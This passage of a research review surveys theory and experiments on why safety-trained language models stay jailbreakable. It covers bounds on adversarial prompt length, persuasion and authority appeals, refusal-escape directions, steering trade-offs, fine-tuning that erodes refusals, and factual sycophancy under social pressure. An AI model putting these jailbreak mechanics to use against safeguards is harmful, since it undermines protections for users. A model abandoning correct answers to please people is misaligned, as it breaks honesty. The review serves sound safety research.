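sentences can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With doubling and an ε of 0.1, that is 12 sentences for a weight of 1% and 19 for 0.01%. These numbers are higher than 7 and 14 because the theorem requires the bad generator to take over almost completely, while the example stops at one half.

The same arithmetic shows that some common safeguards help little. One is to generate n replies and show the user only the best-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues prove that this adds (log n)/β sentences, so in the doubling example the attacker needs about ten more sentences when the reply is the best of 1,000. A fixed safety instruction at the start of every conversation helps more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

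The model's own replies in a conversation also count as evidence. When the model politely refuses an early request, it adds well-behaved text that the attacker then has to outweigh. By the same logic, an early reply that goes along with the user should help the attacker, which may be part of why commitment was the most effective technique in the persuasion experiments.

### What has to be true of the model

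Splitting the model in two assumes nothing about it, because any probability distribution can be written as a weighted sum of two others. The argument depends instead on two assumptions about the generators. The first is that the bad generator stays bad after every possible prompt. Real sources of text don't behave this way, since people who post insults in one thread post recipes in another. The second is that the two generators remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, so that the fortieth sentence is as informative as the first. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of this second assumption is enough, with longer prompts.

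The requirement that w be above zero is easy to meet. A language model's final step turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which gives every token a probability above zero, so ordinary training never makes a reply impossible. But w can be so small that the theorem is of no practical use. If log(1/w) were 1,000 and β were 1, the prompt the theorem guarantees would be more than 1,000 sentences long.

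Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate realistic values using Meta's Llama models. Nobody can extract the true generators from a finished model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show the negative side of a trait, such as agreeableness, and used it as a stand-in for the bad generator. They estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30, so w was between about one in 11 trillion and one in 66 million. They put β between 5 and 20, so a single sentence multiplied the odds by at least 148. The ordinary chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences of text from the disagreeable copy, close to what the fitted curve predicted. A default safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

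The other trait they tested was opposition to immigration. Developers presumably train much harder against weapons instructions than against rudeness or political opinions, so three sentences may be a poor guide to the requests that matter most. The theory also scores only the next sentence, so a model that opens badly and then corrects itself would count as a failure.

A side result from Wolf and colleagues would support the rival account, in which the vulnerability comes from post-training. They found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model. Suppose that safety training cuts w from 1% to 0.01% but also raises β fivefold, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by 32 instead of 2. The attacker then needs three sentences instead of seven, so the trained model would behave better by default but be easier to jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues offer this only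 as a conjecture, and their measurements used stand-ins for both generators.

The theorem only partly covers an attacker with limited effort. It limits the length of the prompt but not the work of finding it, and the proof draws the prompt from a bad generator that an outsider doesn't have. A further result shows that most sufficiently long samples from the bad generator would work, and the Llama experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can replace it, but the attacker still needs the means to train that model. The theorem also concerns a model with fixed weights, used on its own, so it doesn't cover a separate output filter or whether further training makes old behaviour return.

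We can learn even less from some impossibility results. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy that blocks unacceptable prompts. The proof doesn't show how to construct such a prompt, and it's possible that no one will ever think of one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites work showing that methods which only weaken bad behaviour "cannot theoretically guarantee safety". That is correct, but a method can make attacks very difficult without guaranteeing safety.

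The theorem also applies whether or not the prompt resembles human conversation. The best prompt is whatever text the bad generator is much more likely to write than the good one, which could be a sister's plea, a page of insults or a string of symbols. If each appeal to authority independently multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.6, the figure from the persuasion experiments, ten of them would raise a 1% chance of compliance to more than one half. The effects probably don't combine this way, since models became less compliant when they detected an attempt to persuade them. In the theory's terms, a clumsy appeal is text that the good generator is more likely to follow with a refusal, so repeating it would reduce the attacker's chance of success.

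### What safety training passes on

Whether real models behave like mixtures is an empirical question. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested it with small models whose training text they controlled completely. They generated sequences from five artificial sources, so that they knew the true weight of each, and trained models on them from scratch. Then they gave the models more and more examples from one source and measured how well they predicted the next. For two sources, a perfect Bayesian learner would give the next example the probability

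(ρ₁·p₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂·p₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁·p₁^(Kn) + ρ₂·p₂^(Kn))

where n is the number of examples so far, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the starting weights, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each source gives to such an example, and K is how much the model learns from each one. If safety training only changes the weights, fitting this curve before and after should show ρ moving and p staying put.

A little fine-tuning on one favoured source did roughly that, shifting the weights sharply while leaving the model's knowledge of the other sources mostly intact. Heavier fine-tuning also reduced that knowledge, though bigger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour without making it harder to learn from examples. This supports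 the second step of the argument for the amount of training this model received, but the toy models give reason to doubt that the step holds for every amount.

The fits are also consistent with explanations other than the mixture. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law from the many-shot study. Over the whole curve, the two formulas fitted almost equally well. After fine-tuning, a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation fitted slightly better than either.

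There is a more direct mathematical reason to expect old habits to survive. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for drifting away from the model they started with. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, build on a known solution to this problem. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(reward/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Here λ is the strength of the penalty. For a choice between complying and refusing, it follows that

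odds of complying after training = odds before × exp((r_comply − r_refuse)/λ)

where r_comply and r_refuse are the rewards for each reply. If refusing earns one point more and λ is 0.1, training divides the odds by about 22,000. It never makes them zero. And if an appeal to authority multiplied the odds by 1.6 before training, it still multiplies them by 1.6 afterwards, provided that the reward for each reply doesn't depend on the appeal.

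This is a precise version of the claim that safety training suppresses social patterns without erasing them. The claim could fail if a developer gives compliance a lower reward when the prompt contains a manipulative appeal, because the factor of 1.6 then shrinks. The formula also doesn't establish that the habit came from pretraining, since the starting model in this theory has usually been through instruction training already. Finally, the formula describes a perfect optimum, and the three common training algorithms that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured (PPO, GRPO and DPO) all fell well short of it.

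### Imitating the text and changing the wording

The mixture theorem assumes the bad generator exists. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) try to derive the bad behaviour from the training text. They split each prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. For example, "tutorial on making a cake" is a concept, and "tell me how to" is a query. An attacker who wants instructions for making a bomb can change the wording but has to keep the concept, because an answer about something else would be useless to them.

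Their first theorem is a PAC-Bayesian bound. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and bounds of this kind limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Su and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, which is 0 if the model's replies follow the same distribution as the text it should imitate and 1 if they have nothing in common. On prompts about harmful concepts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

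average error ≤ (1/h)·(training error + √((D + log(1/δ))/(2n)))

Here h is the share of prompts in the corpus that concern harmful concepts, n is the number of prompts, and D measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. A model that has learned its corpus well must therefore imitate harmful material well if the corpus contains a fair amount of it.

The bound is informative only if enough of the prompts concern harmful concepts. Suppose the training error and the square root add up to 0.02. If 10% of the prompts concern harmful concepts, the error on them is at most 0.2, so the imitation is close. If 1% do, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The bound therefore doesn't constrain a model whose developer has filtered the corpus until harmful material is rare. This doesn't prove that the filtered model is safe, but the theorem gives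 no reason to think filtering is futile.

Under this result, the vulnerability comes from harmful content in the training text rather than from social habits. A corpus of chemistry manuals with no conversations could satisfy every condition. The proof also assumes that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the corpus contains far more distinct prompts than the model has parameters. Su and colleagues support the second assumption with an estimate of how often different prompts occur.

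Their second theorem concerns jailbreaks after safety training, and its title is "Jailbreak is unavoidable". For one harmful concept, imagine a list of all m replies the model might give, harmful and safe. The model's behaviour is then a point in space with m coordinates, one for the probability of each reply. The point is in the harmful zone if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least p. By rewording the request, the attacker can move the point up to a distance ε towards that zone. Su and colleagues prove that the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

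1 − c·(1 − Φ(a + ε·√(m − 1)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and a grows with the number of harmful replies. The important quantity, c, measures how tightly safety training has packed models into the part of the safe zone that the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread over all possible behaviour.

If Φ is 0.99 and c is 10, a jailbreak exists with probability at least 90%. If c is 200, the lower bound falls to −1, which is true of any probability. Safety training aims to concentrate models in the safest region, and in a space with so many dimensions, even moderate concentration can make c enormous. But Φ also approaches 1 quickly as m grows, so whether the bound is informative depends on the model. Calling jailbreaks "unavoidable" overstates the result, since good safety training could make the bound meaningless.

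Two of the assumptions are also close to the conclusion. One is that a model can still produce harmful replies after safety training. Su and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers extracted such replies from safety-trained models just by changing how the program picks tokens. The other is that the attacker can find wordings that move the model a distance ε towards harm, which is most of what a sceptic would want proved.

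The theorem represents limited effort with ε. Su and colleagues suggest that a larger ε could stand for a larger computing budget, but they don't say how to convert one into the other. The number of attempts needed is easier to estimate. If p is 1%, an attacker who had found the right wording would need about 100 tries on average to get one harmful reply. The analysis covers single prompts, and Su and colleagues concede that it may not fully account for conversations over several turns.

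The theory did lead them to a practical change. The penalty for drift keeps a model close to the starting model's replies, including its harmful replies to harmful prompts. So for harmful prompts only, they measured drift from what the starting model would say if the prompt began with a reminder about ethical standards. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, this cut the average attack success rate across plain requests and ten kinds of attack from 42% to 37%. The helpfulness score on MT-bench fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

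Preference training barely changed how often persuasion worked. Attacks based on the techniques that Zeng and colleagues collected succeeded 26.75% of the time before preference training, 28.75% after ordinary preference training and 27% after the modified version. Differences that small could be due to chance. If they aren't, preference training slightly increased susceptibility to persuasion, even though it reduced the success of most other attacks.

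### An explanation without conversation

Jailbreaks that use gibberish strings have always been hard to explain as a result of pretraining on human text. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's architecture, which would cover both gibberish and appeals to family.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a prompt is a point in a space with very many dimensions. Chen, Liu and Cao imagine sliding gradually from a harmful prompt that the model refuses to a jailbreak that it answers. At each point, there is a direction g in which a small change would most increase the tendency to answer. There is also a set of directions U in which a small change would alter what harmful thing the model takes the prompt to be asking for. They subtract from g the part that lies in U:

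R = g − (projection of g onto U)

The remainder, R, is a refusal-escape direction. In two dimensions, if g is (3, 4) and U is the first axis, R is (0, 4). A small step of length t along the second axis then raises the answering signal by 4t without changing how the model understands the request. In an ideally trained model, R would be zero, because the decision to refuse would depend only on what the request means.

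Chen and colleagues then trace R back through the model. A language model is a chain of blocks, and the chain rule of calculus carries a sensitivity at the output back to the input one block at a time. At block t,

R_t = B_t + J_t*·R_(t+1)

where R_t is the escape direction as it appears at that block, J_t* carries the later part back through the block, and B_t is the new part that the block adds. Repeating this down to the input splits R into contributions from each kind of operation in the model. They come from normalization (which rescales numbers), self-attention (which passes information between tokens), feed-forward layers, and residual connections (which add a block's input to its output). A last contribution, the terminal source, is the part of the answering signal at the end of the model that has no connection to its reading of the harmful request. The split is exact, but so is an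 itemized bill, and the bill can still come to zero.

The argument for a trade-off starts with the contributions from normalization, residual connections and the terminal source, which training can't adjust directly. Under the theory's assumptions, each contribution is either zero throughout a region or nonzero nearly everywhere in it. The attention and feed-forward layers therefore have to cancel these contributions while also producing the model's ordinary answers.

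The conflict comes from a property of analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes polynomials. A polynomial that equals zero on any interval equals zero everywhere. Likewise, if the attention and feed-forward layers exactly cancel the escape directions throughout a region of harmful prompts, that determines what they do in the whole connected region around it, including for harmless prompts. If answering the harmless prompts well requires the layers to do anything else, no setting of the model's weights can satisfy both requirements.

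The result depends on the two requirements being different. Chen and colleagues expect this to hold in every real model but say they haven't proved it. The theorem also covers only exact cancellation throughout a region. A developer might be satisfied with shrinking the escape directions until attacks become rare, and Chen and colleagues leave the trade-offs of doing that to future work. Finally, the reasoning applies only to small changes. In networks with on-off switches or separate routes for different inputs, it also requires the harmful and harmless prompts to lie in a region where the switches and routes stay the same.

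The proof does not involve the training text. A model trained only on encyclopedia articles or machine-written text would face the same conflict if it had the same architecture and met the same conditions. So if the theorem explains jailbreaks, removing human conversation from the corpus would not help. The theorem supports something like the fourth step, the claim that removing the vulnerability requires giving something up, but it is not evidence that conversational text is the cause.

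Chen and colleagues examined 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of five models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and five attack methods. Some attacks add optimised nonsense and others wrap the request in a plausible scenario. Along the path from refused prompt to jailbreak, the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering. Many jailbreaks worked within the first 5% of the path.

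The first of these findings is less impressive than it sounds, partly because of how Chen and colleagues measured U. They used the model's sensitivity at the original prompt, which makes the escape direction zero there by definition. They then added blank positions for the jailbreak's extra tokens. Since U has no component in those positions, any effect of the added tokens counts as escape. They also studied only successful jailbreaks, and they suggest comparing these with failed attempts and harmless rewordings. Without that comparison, it's hard to know whether the escape directions are specific to jailbreaks or appear whenever someone adds words to a prompt.

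The theory doesn't cover attackers with limited effort. It allows tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, but someone typing into a chatbot can only choose whole tokens. A nonzero escape direction shows that some change to those numbers weakens the refusal. It doesn't guarantee that a typed prompt can exploit this weakness, or put an upper limit on how long finding one would take.

### How the price grows with the strength of the intervention

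Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. In representation engineering, also called steering, they find a direction that separates good replies from bad ones and add a vector in that direction to the model's hidden layers. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) worked out the benefits and drawbacks of this method in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

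Write r for the size of the vector and B₀ for the model's behaviour score without steering, again between −1 and +1. The score with steering is at least

tanh(k·r + arctanh(B₀))

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, and k measures how well the vector separates good replies from bad ones. Helpfulness here means P, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If it starts at P₀, then with steering it is at most

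P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + q²r²/2))

where q measures how much noise the vector adds to unrelated answers, and a is a number no greater than 1 that makes the bound looser.

Wolf and colleagues summarize this as a linear gain in alignment and a quadratic loss of helpfulness, but each description holds for only part of the range. The gain is roughly linear in the middle of the curve and fades as the score approaches 1. If the model already misbehaves almost every time, small vectors have almost no effect. The loss is proportional to r² only for small vectors. For large ones, the limit on correct answers falls in proportion to 1/r², so doubling the vector cuts the limit to about a quarter.

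The table shows the results of the two formulas for a model with a starting score of −0.5 that answers 80% of questions correctly. The values used are k = 1, q = 0.5 and a = 1, and those for k and q are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to Llama 2 13B.

| Size of vector r | Behaviour score, at least | Correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 73% |
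| 4 | 0.998 | 57% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 23% |

Increasing the size of the steering vector from 0 to 2 turns a model that usually misbehaves into one that rarely does, and lowers accuracy by seven points. Going from 4 to 10 improves behaviour very little and ruins the model. In tests on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B, a vector of size 2.5 was enough to reverse behaviour such as answering harmful requests or agreeing with racist statements, with a modest loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and other subjects. Performance on programming tasks also peaked near zero steering and fell in both directions. The curves had the predicted shapes, but the value of k that fitted the behaviour scores was 0.5 to 3, well above the 0.1 to 0.4 that the researchers estimated from the model's internal activity.

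Steering and prompting both multiply the odds of good or bad behaviour, so their effects can be compared. A behaviour score of tanh(x) means that the odds of a good reply are e^(2x), so steering multiplies those odds by at least e^(2kr). In the mixture model, a hostile prompt of n sentences multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by about e^(βn). If both theories held at once, a developer could cancel the prompt by setting 2kr equal to βn, so the vector would have to grow in proportion to the length of the attack. Wolf and colleagues prove that a large enough vector produces a good reply to any adversarial prompt, but they assume that the vector still separates good replies from bad ones under attack. Preparing for very long prompts also puts a developer at the bottom of the table.

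The loss of helpfulness depends on a different assumption, that the vector acts as random noise on questions unrelated to the behaviour. Random noise hurts a model that is mostly right because most of the answers it can change are correct. The argument about social patterns predicts a different loss, in which a model becomes worse at helping a nurse because it has lost the deference to expertise that also made it easy to fool. In the steering theory, the model gets worse at genetics questions because the vector disturbs its internal activity, and a vector that made it more cheerful would do the same.

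The result also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary safety training. Wolf and colleagues show that a single step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering. But training takes many small steps and can correct for side effects along the way, so the changes needn't act as random noise on everything else. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves helpfulness better than steering does.

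### Whether there has to be a price

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the most general statement of what safety training costs. They prove that the largest possible gain in average reward is exactly

λ × (KL(start‖trained) + KL(trained‖start))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Any gain requires some drift from the starting model. They use drift as a proxy for lost capability, but a model can drift without losing capability. For example, a model that has learned to refuse a request for a biological weapon has drifted by definition, but nobody would call it less useful.

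In their tests on two tasks, one of them safety training, choosing the best of several replies came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO produced much less reward for the same drift. Some of the drift that safety training now causes therefore comes from inefficient algorithms, and better ones could reduce it. Choosing among several replies takes extra computation, because the developer has to generate all of them.

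Other researchers have tried to make models safer without reducing their general abilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that projects each training step so that, to a first approximation, performance on a reference set of general examples doesn't change. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts safety updates to changes that preserve general abilities, and includes a proof that a direction that improves safety remains. The geometry is the same as for refusal-escape directions. An attacker who wants to move along (3, 4) without changing the first coordinate moves along (0, 4) instead, and a developer who wants to make a model safer without changing what it knows removes the unwanted component in the same way.

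These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues, whose theorem is about removing every escape direction exactly, whereas the projection methods are only meant to improve safety. But the results make it hard to claim that every gain in safety must mathematically reduce usefulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, reaches a similar judgement from the experimental literature and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming "unavoidable utility loss".

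The protection covers only the examples used to define general ability. A training step can leave the model's behavior on all of them unchanged and still teach it to dismiss a user who says she is a nurse.

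## Experiments that separate pretraining from later training

To find out which stage of training makes models easy to jailbreak, experimenters have to hold one stage fixed and vary the other, which usually means training many models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models.

### The same data, trained again

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a model with the same weaknesses. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each. The collection includes three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes, and every run used 100 billion tokens. Runs of the same recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the text.

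All 75 base models received the same safety training, using a public method called Tülu 3. Each was trained twice, with the training examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 finished models. Each finished model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million replies in all. An automatic judge marked each reply as a refusal or not, which gave every model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one for each prompt.

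Chang and colleagues compared models by correlating their profiles. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models wouldn't correlate at 1. To remove this noise, they calculated

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a·ρ_b)

where r is the raw correlation between models a and b, and ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's profile agrees with itself across different samples of its replies. For example, a raw correlation of 0.930 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

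| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation over all jailbreaks | Correlation without template and request effects | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run adds 0.173 to the correlation, while sharing a data recipe adds only 0.032. The three figures were in the same order for all 25 recipes. In additional tests of one recipe, sharing a run added about 0.2 for models with 150 million parameters and for models with 300 million.

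Even the lowest correlation, 0.779, looks high, partly because some jailbreaks work on nearly every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. The researchers could remove this common part for 1,212 of the prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 jailbreak templates. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. This left only the effect of the particular combination of template and request, for which two runs of the same recipe correlated at only 0.421.

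In the last column of the table, a jailbreak counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. More important for someone testing attacks, the most effective template on one model was still the most effective in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

### Pretraining matters, but the text may not

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, but the base model still made a large difference to which jailbreaks worked. Much of what decides whether a particular jailbreak works must therefore be in place before safety training begins, which supports an origin in pretraining.

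Two models trained on the same corpus were barely more alike than two models trained on different corpora. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that particular weaknesses come from the text. If a model gives in to a certain plea because the corpus is full of people giving in to it, a second model trained on the same corpus should give in to it too.

Much of the difference seems to be due to chance. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, initial parameters and order of text. The finished models correlated with the original run's models, and with each other, at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a separate check, runs with the same seed already differed after one training step. A developer who retrained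 a model in exactly the same way would therefore get a new set of weaknesses.

The pretraining text does affect a model's profile. The researchers correctly identified the data recipe from the profile for 24 of 50 models, compared with about two expected from guessing. But they could identify the individual pretraining run from the profile for all 75 runs, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were usually enough.

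The experiment also can't detect the effect of anything that all 25 corpora have in common. Similarly, twin studies can show that genes affect differences in height, but not that genes give people two legs, because almost nobody differs in that. If every corpus contains enough deference to experts to teach a model the habit, all the models would learn it, and it wouldn't show up as an effect of the recipe.

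The models had many weaknesses in common. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke models from other recipes 92% as often. Pretraining on human conversation could explain this, but so could the shared safety training, next-token objective or architecture. The prompts also weren't matched pairs differing only in a social cue, so the results don't show whether appeals to authority or family vary less between runs than other jailbreaks do.

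### How often a model breaks

The data recipe does little to determine which jailbreaks succeed, but it has a larger effect on how often they do. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in post-training. So a developer's choice of text may well make a model easier or harder to jailbreak overall.

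These shares are much less certain than the correlations. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a different automatic judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's share rose to 49%.

The recipes also differ in many ways besides how much conversation they contain, but one comparison comes close to testing conversation directly. By the judge's count, models trained on the corpus Dolma 1.7 failed to refuse 54.5% of the time, and models trained on a version without Reddit, one of the web's largest discussion sites, failed 53.8% of the time. The researchers' noise estimates imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for a difference between two recipes, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The version without Reddit also still contained many other human exchanges.

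The most vulnerable recipe, at 66.4%, kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated as most educational. This result fits poorly with the idea that informal conversation is the main source of the vulnerability, though one unusual recipe is weak evidence. Experiments that deliberately edit a corpus can test the idea better.

These experiments will need more than one model per corpus, though. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using a single model from each, the recipes ranked in the opposite order to their full averages in 23.4% of comparisons.

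The absolute rates are too high because the judge misclassified many refusals as compliance. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by the judge's labels, but fell to 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. The effect of the pretraining run remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies themselves. With their labels, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs. With the judge's labels for the same replies, the difference was 0.203.

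A model can also fail to refuse without causing harm, especially one this small. The correlations kept the same order when the researchers counted only replies that the judge rated harmful. But their largest models have one billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment on models close to the size of a commercial assistant. Doing so would be expensive, since one extra pretraining run even at this size took eight modern processors about four days.

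### Changing the later training instead

The 0.984 correlation comes from pairs of models that saw the same post-training examples in a different order. That is a much smaller change than a new pretraining run, so the correlation isn't evidence that post-training matters little. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data for one recipe, sharing a pretraining run still added 0.178 to the correlation, so the effect isn't specific to one set of safety examples. But this result doesn't measure how much a model's weaknesses change when its safety data changes.

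Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, made the larger change, though they studied cognitive biases rather than jailbreaks. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. They tested the models for 32 biases, including in-group bias and the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality. For each bias, they compared a neutral prompt with one that included the biasing element, much as the persuasion experiments did.

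Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave a similar result. This makes it more plausible that pretraining also shapes how models respond to persuasion. But OLMo and T5 have different architectures as well as different corpora, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

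Fine-tuning still greatly changed how strongly the biases showed. One test measured whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, with 0 meaning no bias. T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning affects how it shows. Alternatively, base models may follow test instructions too poorly to show a consistent bias. In either case, a base model that seems unaffected by a social cue could still be the source of a susceptibility that appears later.

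### The last 1% of pretraining

A difference from pretraining can stay hidden even after a model has learned to follow instructions. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of the original amount. Each copy got a different kind of text: ordinary web text, filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

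All six then had the same post-training. After fine-tuning on example answers, which included refusals, they performed almost identically on tests of refusal, instruction following and general ability. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The researchers used preferences about helpfulness, and measured

refusal lost = refusal rate before DPO − refusal rate after DPO

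on plainly harmful requests. The web-text model lost 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model lost 24.0. The gap was wider when they trained the two models by reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1.

Another test found that the safety text gave more protection when it came last. Two copies of the model saw the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points in the copy that saw the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the copy that saw it first. Copying refusal phrases doesn't explain the protection either, since the text about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit.

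This is good evidence that pretraining affects how well safety training lasts, but the effect may be small in practice. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already seen four trillion, the protection fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were, so the surviving effect was mostly a general tendency to refuse. The researchers used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so they didn't test whether the model was harder to manipulate.

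The losses in refusal give some support to the rival account that blames post-training. Training that rewarded only helpfulness, or only correct arithmetic, removed much of the refusal that fine-tuning had just taught. Preference training can therefore weaken a model's defences without teaching it a new social habit.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that safety training is so easy to undo because fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring, and attribute it to the far larger amount of data used in pretraining.

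Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to store, since −log₂(1/8) = 3, so a model that predicts text well can store it in less space. They imagine a model of limited size compressing several datasets together. To keep the total number of bits small, the model has to fit the largest dataset best, because errors there add more bits.

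They then add a small third dataset, which stands for further fine-tuning, and work out how much worse the model fits the other two. Up to a constant factor,

worsening on alignment data ≈ k × worsening on pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If a model learned from a trillion tokens in pretraining and a billion in alignment training, k is 1,000. A little extra training would then disturb the aligned behaviour on the order of a thousand times as much as the rest. In the spring analogy, the larger dataset is the stiffer spring, so the same force stretches it less.

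The researchers say the theorem's main theoretical weakness is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text. It also assumes the model learns all the datasets together, when real models learn them one after another. Lu and colleagues found that training on the same text in a different order gave very different results, which a theory based only on the sizes of the datasets can't explain.

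In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but became unsafe faster, and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

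They also varied the amount of pretraining, using versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. More pretraining made the first drop in safety steeper and the later decline slower, as the theory predicts. Larger Qwen models showed the same pattern. Another possible explanation is that models with more parameters or more pretraining learn faster from any new examples, including unsafe ones.

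Elasticity supports only one step in the argument about human conversation, the claim that safety training suppresses old behaviour without erasing it. The theory depends on how much text a model learned from, not on whether that text is conversational. The experiments also used further fine-tuning, which requires access to the model's parameters or a developer's fine-tuning service. A jailbreak changes only the prompt, and a model that can be retrained with a few hundred examples isn't necessarily easy to jailbreak.

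### Does post-training create the weakness?

If preference training makes models give in to people, base models should be hard to sway. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. Factual sycophancy is when a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question under social pressure. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

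Each question had one true and one false answer, and the researchers used only questions that a model got right without pressure. They then added a line that endorsed the false answer. An endorsement from an expert changed the model's answer 55% of the time, one from a random person 46% and one from a majority 21%. When the endorsement came from the user, the rate rose from 17% for a very unsure user to 47% for a very sure one. Offering a reward for the false answer changed the model's answer 33% of the time.

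Base models also switched to the false answer, doing so 23.3% of the time across the matched pairs, compared with 16.3% for the tuned versions. The tuned model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had four billion parameters or fewer. So post-training didn't create this weakness, and usually reduced it in larger models.

The two kinds of model aren't completely distinct, because some pretraining corpora include instruction examples. Dolma 1.7, one of the corpora in the jailbreak experiment, includes Flan, a large collection of such examples. Even so, these examples are unlikely to account for most of the effect in every family.

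De Marez and colleagues also worked out how tuning helps. They measured a model's preference for the truth as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

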